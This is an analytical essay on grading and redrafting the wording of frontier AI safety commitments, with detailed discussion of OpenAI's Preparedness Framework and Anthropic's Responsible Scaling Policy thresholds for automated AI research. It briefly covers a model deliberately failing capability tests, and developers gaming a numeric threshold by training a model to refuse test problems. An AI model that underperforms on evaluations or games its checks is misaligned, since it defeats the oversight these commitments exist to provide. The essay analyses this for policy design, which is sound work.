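A commitment's strength can also change a great deal while its clarity stays the same. Wang and colleagues describe how the White House altered the scope of its commitments in September 2023. The July version applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the September version applied to models more powerful overall than the company's own best. A company that trailed its rivals could release its best model yet without being covered by the July version, but the September version would cover that model. Both versions would get the same score for vagueness, because "overall more powerful" is equally vague in each.

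### Broad wording that strengthens one

A rater who treats all breadth as a fault will penalise some of the strictest promises. "We will not deploy any model until our auditor has approved it" covers everything from a frontier system to a small spelling corrector, but a rater might mark it down for calling its scope "any model", which can look overbroad or undefined. If the company narrows the phrase to "any model trained with more than 10^26 operations", the company's score will rise even though it can now deploy every smaller model without approval.

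OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model carries the same risk. "Development" is broad, and a critic could reasonably ask for a definition. If OpenAI defined it as training runs above a certain size, the clause would be easier to check, but it would also explicitly permit the smaller runs that OpenAI continued during August 2026.

Careful reviewers can notice when narrow wording weakens a promise. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Meta because its framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk". But the institute advises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds quantitative or measurable, and a company could follow that advice by choosing a number that hardly any model will reach. Before giving credit for a new definition, a rater should therefore ask which models it would remove from the commitment.

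### Blaming the drafter for open texture

A rater can find open texture in any word, so deductions for it would mostly reflect how many unusual cases the rater could imagine. The leading companies' frameworks would also tend to lose the most marks, because raters usually read them most closely.

Scores would also change when events exposed a problem in wording that had stayed the same. Few raters would have flagged "external deployment" in OpenAI's framework in June 2026, but almost any rater would have after the attack on Hugging Face in July. If the score fell between those dates, OpenAI's drafting would appear to have got worse, although the text had not changed. The Future of Life Institute keeps most of its indicators stable so that it can track companies over time, and such comparisons work only if a change in the score reflects a change in what the company wrote or did.

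Drafters still deserve some blame for missing a case they could easily have foreseen. A company can also fairly be judged on how it looks for surprises and responds to them, which Stelling and colleagues score under separate criteria. Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% for committing to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. On a related criterion, Meta scored 75%, much higher than most, for having a way to add newly discovered risks to its assessments after release. These criteria are about risks rather than wording, but a company that looks for new risks is more likely to notice when its wording no longer fits them.

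### A profile instead of a total

Someone who wants to avoid these distortions could publish a short profile of each flagged phrase, recording its kind, its position in the trigger or the duty, who decides what it requires, and how many cases it affects. For Alder and Birch, the profile might look like this (the people who decide are invented too):

| Phrase | Kind | Position | Who decides | Cases affected, out of 100 |
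|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a large share" (Alder) | Vague | Trigger | Head of testing | 10 undecided |
| "biology … and … hacking … or … autonomy" (Birch) | Ambiguous | Trigger | Nobody named | 40 with opposite answers |
| "restrict access" (both) | General | Duty | Head of sales | None undecided; mildest response is a cap on requests |
| "publish a summary" (both) | General | Duty | Press office | None undecided; mildest response is one paragraph |
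| "a model" (both) | Open texture | Trigger | Nobody named | None yet; assumes that companies test models singly |

The table suggests different concerns about the two companies. Birch should first decide which reading of its trigger it intends. At both companies, the person who chooses how to restrict access also loses revenue by restricting it, which a count of unclear phrases would not have shown.

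A term's position in a clause helps show whether its breadth makes the promise stricter or looser. In more complicated clauses, the rater can state the effect directly.

Frameworks often give at least some information about who decides. Ten of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 50% or more for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. But later versions can drop this information. Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils, which a later version replaced with an "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute assessed a still later version and found it unclear which internal body could stop a deployment independently of the company's executives. A profile would record the replacement of the councils as a change in who decides, even if every threshold had stayed the same.

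The number of cases is the hardest entry to fill in. One method is to apply the phrase to the developer's past models and the ones it is likely to build next, then report a range. The estimate needs a date because the number can change as models improve. For example, the ambiguity in OpenAI's cybersecurity row probably affected GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, but by July it may have affected none of the company's newest models.

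A count also treats all cases as equally important, so a rater who has time should describe the most dangerous affected case. Raters should record explicit permissions and silences on their own lines, because neither belongs to any of the four kinds.

### When one number is enough

A profile of a real framework could run to dozens of rows, and few people would read it. A single grade, such as a C+, is easier for a journalist to report and a job applicant to remember. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Companies are unlikely to respond to a rating that nobody reads.

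A simple score may also contain fewer mistakes, because raters don't have to agree on which of the four kinds is present. Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions partly because narrower criteria leave less to the scorer's judgement, though they admit this may lose valuable information.

Simplicity doesn't guarantee agreement, however. Their two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of 480 answers, and they named the commitments' ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement. About 53% of the final answers were "yes". If both scorers had said "yes" that often, they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be roughly 0.51, which is usually called "moderate".

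Comparability is a weaker argument for a single score than it first appears, because the score only allows comparisons within one index, and readers will compare scores across indexes too. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. They report that AI Lab Watch's scorecard gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The results differ mainly because AI Lab Watch also looks at what companies do outside their frameworks.

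Combining the four kinds into a single score does no harm if the score is used only to choose which clauses to examine more closely, because any kind of latitude is a reason to look. It also does no harm when the phrases being compared differ in only one respect. For example, if two companies' triggers are identical except for one vague word, and the same sort of person applies them, the number of borderline cases is a good score.

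A single score also does little harm if the detail behind it is published. A rater can always combine separate scores into a total, but can't split the total back into them without that detail. Stelling and colleagues published their quotations and reasoning for all 780 marks, so anyone could sort that evidence by kind without assessing the 12 frameworks again.

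## Choosing a redraft that fits the kind

Knowing which kind of latitude a commitment has helps even more with rewriting it than with grading it, because each kind needs a different repair. An ambiguous phrase needs a decision about which reading the developer means. A vague phrase needs a cutoff or a rule for borderline cases. A general phrase needs more detail, or a named person who will supply it by a deadline. A drafter can't remove open texture but can say in advance how to handle unforeseen cases.

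### One commitment, four repairs

This invented commitment combines the flawed phrases from earlier examples:

> If a model solves a large share of the 50 problems in our hacking test, we will restrict our staff's access to the model and will not release it to customers without an audit signed by our outside auditor.

The ambiguity should go first. Until the company decides whether "without an audit" is about the model or the customer, the drafter can't tell what else the sentence needs. This is a policy decision, so the drafter has to take it to someone with the authority to make it. Suppose the company wants an audit of the model. The drafter can then restructure the sentence:

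> If a model solves a large share of the 50 problems in our hacking test, then until our outside auditor has signed an audit of that model, we will restrict our staff's access to it and will not release it to any customer.

Moving "until" in front of both duties also settles how long the limits on staff last, which the first version left out. A definition ("'audit' means an audit of the model") would also have worked, and is better if the word recurs throughout a framework.

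Reed Dickerson, an American law professor who wrote standard manuals on drafting statutes, thought lawyers should stop using "ambiguity" to include vagueness. He considered ambiguity a disease of language, but vagueness only sometimes a disease and often a benefit. One of his rules for drafters was to express the same idea in the same way every time, and different ideas differently. OpenAI's drafters broke this rule by adding "standards" after "security controls" in only the cybersecurity row.

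The next repair is to "a large share". It is vague along a single scale, so a number works well:

> If a model solves 30 or more of the 50 problems in our hacking test, given ten attempts at each, or if we cannot rule out that it would, then until our outside auditor has signed an audit of that model, we will restrict our staff's access to it and will not release it to any customer.

The company had to add the number of attempts, since a model that fails a problem once may solve it on the eighth try. The "cannot rule out" clause covers doubtful results, such as those of a model that seems to be failing on purpose. If several features mattered and no single test measured them all, worked examples would do better than a number. The company could describe one existing model that would have needed the audit and one that would not, and explain the difference.

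"Restrict our staff's access" is general, and the company can repair it with a minimum and a named decider:

> If a model solves 30 or more of the 50 problems in our hacking test, given ten attempts at each, or if we cannot rule out that it would, we will allow only staff whom our head of security has approved by name to use it, will log everything they do with it, and will not release it to any customer. These limits will stay in place until our outside auditor has signed an audit of that model. Within seven days of the test, our head of security will decide whether to add further limits and will publish the decision.

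Requiring logging and approval by name rules out the mildest measures. The company leaves the rest to its head of security because it doesn't yet know what a particular model will need. A complete list of measures would be easier for outsiders to check, but harder to adapt.

That leaves "a model", which seems clear today. The company keeps the text above and adds a second paragraph:

> This commitment is meant to prevent our models from attacking other people's computers, or helping anyone else do so, before an outsider has checked the models. If we or the auditor doubt whether the commitment covers a case, the auditor will decide within 14 days based on that purpose, and we will treat the case as covered until then. We will review the wording every six months and after any security incident.

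Suppose the company now builds the team of four models that solve 12 problems each but 41 together. The auditor can raise the question even if the company would rather not. The team stays off the market while the auditor decides, and the purpose is a reason to cover it, because a team that solves 41 problems is as dangerous as a single model that does. A review every six months could have come too late on its own. The drafter also has to word the purpose carefully, because a purpose limited to stopping customers from misusing models would not help with a model that attacks somebody during a test.

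The finished text is more than four times as long as the original, and it still has flaws. "Security incident", for example, is vague.

### Repairs that don't match

Numbers make a sentence look precise, so drafters may add them whatever the problem is. Suppose the company had kept the original ambiguity and promised not to release the model "to customers without an audit signed in the last 90 days". It would still be unclear whether a bank with a recent audit of its own could have the unaudited model, because the 90-day limit could apply to an audit of the model or of the customer.

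Anthropic had a similar problem in February 2026, when it asked 16 employees how likely its Claude Opus 4.6 model was to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five initially gave answers other than "unlikely" (a chance below 50%). Anthropic followed up and reported that they had either been forecasting "an easier or different threshold" or become more pessimistic on reflection. According to *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, one of the five never directly answered the intended question. METR recommended letting employees give any percentage. This would have made the answers more exact, but not comparable if employees had different thresholds in mind.

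A closed list is the wrong remedy for open texture. Suppose the company defines "model" as "a language model, an image model, or a modified version of either". The team of four is not on the list, so the company can sell it without an audit and cite the definition. Under the old wording, a critic could at least have argued that the team counted as a model. Lawyers use the maxim *expressio unius* for the inference that a list excludes whatever it doesn't mention. It would be better here to make the definition vague again by ending the list with "or any similar system".

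A rule for doubtful cases does not fix "restrict access", because a company that caps each customer at a hundred requests a day has clearly restricted access. Replacing "a large share" with "a substantial proportion" doesn't help either, because the two phrases have much the same borderline cases. A promise to review an ambiguous sentence later at least gets someone to look at it, but until then the company can act on whichever reading it prefers.

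### When to settle the details in advance

Every repair takes somebody's time, and a developer can't foresee everything. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is a well-known economic analysis of whether to settle a law's content before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because drivers know it before they set out, whereas a ban on "excessive" speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was excessive. A good rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time people have to follow or apply it. Rules are therefore usually better when similar situations come up often, and standards when cases are rare and differ from one another.

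Kaplow's analysis implies that developers should settle recurring matters in advance, such as how often they test models, what they log and how quickly they report incidents. But a company's models will cross a given threshold for the first time at most once, and a detailed plan written two years earlier could be useless by then. The analysis therefore gives some support to developers who leave their most serious duties open.

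However, Kaplow assumes that someone other than the driver decides what speed was excessive. If drivers judged their own speed, a standard would be easy to apply but would hardly slow anyone down. A developer that leaves a duty open and later decides for itself what the duty requires is in the same position as those drivers. It could solve this by writing a rule or by letting an outsider make the later decision. Developers could also share thresholds, which would make rules more worthwhile because a dozen companies could use the same drafting work.

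### The debate over the value of vagueness

Endicott goes further than Kaplow, arguing in *The Value of Vagueness* that a vague law can be better than any precise one. His example is the British child-neglect statute. If Parliament had instead set an exact age below which parents may not leave a child alone, say 12, the law would punish parents for leaving a sensible 11-year-old alone during a short trip to the shops, but allow them to leave an anxious 12-year-old alone for a weekend. Precise laws can therefore be arbitrary, as people often say vague ones are. Waldron adds, in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, that a standard such as "reasonable speed" can guide drivers by making them think about the road and the traffic.

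Sorensen denied all this in *Vagueness Has No Function in Law* (2001). He thought that people who praise vagueness usually have generality in mind. A legislature can use a broad term to leave details to others, and it gains nothing from cases that no amount of investigation could settle.

Hrafn Asgeirsson's *On the Instrumental Value of Vagueness in the Law* (2015) also argues that Endicott and Waldron credit vagueness with benefits that come from something else. He thinks the benefits arise because words such as "neglect" depend on several factors, with no fixed way to weigh them against each other. These words are also vague, but their borderline cases don't provide the benefits. Lanius's *Strategic Indeterminacy in the Law* (2019) similarly concludes that vagueness matters less than the debate assumes. He thinks other kinds of indeterminacy, including that of words with several related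 senses, deserve more attention.

Sorensen and Asgeirsson seem right about what makes a phrase like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" useful. It lets reviewers consider refusal rates, monitoring and identity checks together, and weight them differently as attackers change their methods. It probably can't do this without having borderline cases, so Endicott is right that insisting on precision would lose something. But a developer can keep the phrase and add that safeguards count as insufficient whenever its reviewers are in doubt. The reviewers could still weigh the same factors, though the developer would sometimes delay a model whose safeguards were good enough.

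### How precise thresholds fail

A company that must get an audit once its model solves 30 problems has a reason to keep the score below 30. It could end training early, train the model to refuse two of the problems, or give it fewer tools during the test. Vague wording gives the company no exact score to stay under. The "cannot rule out" clause and the statement of purpose in the redraft give the auditor grounds to object to these tricks, so both are worth keeping even after the company has chosen a number.

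Tests also go out of date. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, the model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish it from a more capable model. Anthropic therefore relied on a survey of 16 people.

Anthropic began with much more precise commitments. The first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), set a three-month interval between rounds of testing. In its notes on the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted it had finished one round three days late, and said the delay had produced better tests. It lengthened the interval to six months. It also dropped a rule that it should use 1% of a model's computing power to draw out the model's abilities in tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that a specific list of controls for future safeguards would be "overly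 rigid".

Three days probably made little difference to anybody's safety, but they show why an exact duty can be both valuable and fragile. Nobody could have identified a breach of a promise to test "regularly", but a company can replace an exact rule that it finds inconvenient. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it only technically and seems harmless. He accepts that they must sometimes loosen their rules, but wants a higher bar for doing so when a model is about to cross one. A drafter could include such a bar, for example by stating that a looser threshold never applies to a model already in testing.

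### Anthropic rewords its AI research threshold

Anthropic has publicly revised one threshold several times, which makes it a good test of the scheme. The threshold concerns AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate research, which Anthropic measures by looking at research on AI itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This wording was ambiguous even though it included dates and a ratio. After readers pointed this out, Anthropic acknowledged that it could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity.

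These readings differ greatly. In an illustration that Anthropic added later, a developer in an ordinary year gets 3 times as much computing power and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, so its "effective" scale grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

Now suppose that AI merely doubles researchers' productivity. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter about equally, and algorithmic progress speeds up only by the square root of the gain in labour, which here is a factor of about 1.41. Algorithms would then become 3^1.41, or about 4.7, times as efficient in a year. With the usual 3-fold growth in computing power, effective scale would grow about 14-fold, roughly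 1.2 times the ordinary rate of progress. The AI model would meet the threshold on the productivity reading but fall far short of it on the other reading.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) adopted the progress reading, explicitly excluded the productivity reading and gave the 81-fold example. This was the right way to fix the ambiguity. The example also keeps readers from thinking that twice the progress of a 9-fold year means 18-fold growth.

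Anthropic changed more than the ambiguous phrase, however:

- It stopped comparing progress with the years 2018 to 2024. The new baseline was the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions", which nobody can observe.
- It replaced what "a model could" do with a doubling that the company would "observe or expect".
- It required only that automation was a plausible explanation for much of the doubling.
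- It added a separate route, for models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost. It defined "competitive" as within a factor of 5, a sensible use of a number on a vague word.

Version 3.1 therefore removed an ambiguity but added some vagueness, in words such as "significant". It also made the threshold higher if progress without AI would now be faster than it was in 2018–2024, and lower if it would be slower. Anthropic said on its website that neither of the April updates would "significantly change the substance of the policy", but the policy's changelog listed "some substantive changes" to this threshold, which seems more accurate.

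Version 3.3, in May, replaced a vague phrase in the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old text covered models able to "significantly help" people who might build such weapons. The new text covers models that can substitute for scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team no longer has to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This test is easier to apply than "significantly" and also narrower. Mowshowitz worries about looking only at whether models can replace experts. But Anthropic widened the range of harms to include potential damage comparable to that of COVID-19, where the old threshold required damage "far beyond" it.

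### A second rewording in July

Anthropic revised the AI research threshold again in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Its staff had thought of a case in which overall progress stays constant or slows, but would be far slower without AI. Suppose capabilities improve by 10 points a year, as they did before AI helped, but would now improve by only 5 without it. Progress is double what it would otherwise be, so the main condition in version 3.1 clearly applied. Anthropic decided that this case should not count, because other factors might keep cancelling out the acceleration from AI. The threshold now also requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly, which means at least 20 points a year if the old rate of 10 was the fastest. The acceleration must also seem "likely" to keep growing, whereas version 3.1 required only that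 it could.

The case came up only after Anthropic had published version 3.1, but the wording already settled it fairly clearly, in a way the drafters disliked, so most of the problem was not open texture. Every case that meets the new conditions would also have met the old ones, so the revision narrowed the trigger. Anthropic explained the change openly and added that the threshold was meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that rapidly improves AI. Such a statement of purpose would help with unforeseen cases, but it would be more useful in the threshold than in the changelog, where Anthropic put it. The company also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

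### The November decision

The threshold's factor of 2 soon produced a borderline case. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below that factor. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

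METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, a week after version 3.4 took effect. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic's policy accepts a plausible explanation of why progress has doubled, but has no similar rule for doubt about whether progress has doubled. If the policy had a "cannot rule out" rule for that doubt too, Anthropic would probably have had to treat the threshold as met in July.

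On November 5, METR published a broader study of acceleration at Anthropic. The next day, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. On November 10, it stated in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and the general pace of its progress, not on observations of current models.

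Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. Under version 3.0, before the April rewording, Anthropic would have had to find a model that could compress two years of progress into one. The rewording, which the company had presented as a clarification, let it declare the threshold met before any model had crossed it, and in this case that made the policy more cautious.

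"Expect" is a very general word. It covers a doubling next month and a doubling in 2035, and Anthropic could hardly have intended the threshold to apply whenever its staff expected a doubling in the distant future. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Outsiders can't easily work out these details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A suitable repair would be to add a time limit and a probability, such as "expect, with at least even odds, within six months".

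The April rewording also left a mismatch elsewhere in the policy. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that it concludes "crosses the threshold" for AI research. But the company can now meet that threshold through its overall pace, without any single model crossing it, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's best models became highly capable on November 10 or none of them is yet. The answer affects a requirement for full outside review of heavily redacted risk reports and some promises to delay development, for instance if Anthropic is clearly ahead of all its competitors. Much of this may not matter in the near term, since Anthropic already plans outside review at the threshold and has close rivals. Applying Dickerson's rule would have revealed the problem, because Anthropic was using one phrase for two ideas.

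The duty that follows from meeting the threshold is much looser than the threshold itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects, but Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments". The roadmap includes unconventional security research and logging all critical AI development work. Anthropic also recommends stronger measures to the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In November it was still assessing what meeting the threshold implied. Anthropic had spent three versions working on when the duty begins, so a redrafter might now do more good by setting minimums and deadlines for the duty itself.

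Version 3.4 was still the current one when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

### OpenAI's promised rewrite

OpenAI promised in February 2026 to make the conditional reading of its cybersecurity row more explicit, and by August it was replacing the whole Preparedness Framework. It does not appear to have published the new version by early December. The Frontier Governance Framework came out in May but doesn't settle when the misalignment safeguards apply. In November, OpenAI described safeguards for each stage of a model's development, which may make the dispute less important in practice. But describing current practice doesn't amend the commitment, so the disputed wording remains unsettled.

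OpenAI could settle it with a single line. The unconditional version might read:

> Safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment before any large-scale internal deployment, whether or not the model has Long-range Autonomy.

And the conditional version:

> Safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment before any large-scale internal deployment, if the model also has Long-range Autonomy.

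Either line would remove the ambiguity, though the conditional one commits OpenAI to less. It would also make the duty depend entirely on whether a model has long-range autonomy, and OpenAI said in February that it had no robust tests for that. If OpenAI chooses that version, it should add "or if we cannot rule out that it does". Without those words, the company could again release a model like GPT-5.3-Codex based on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.
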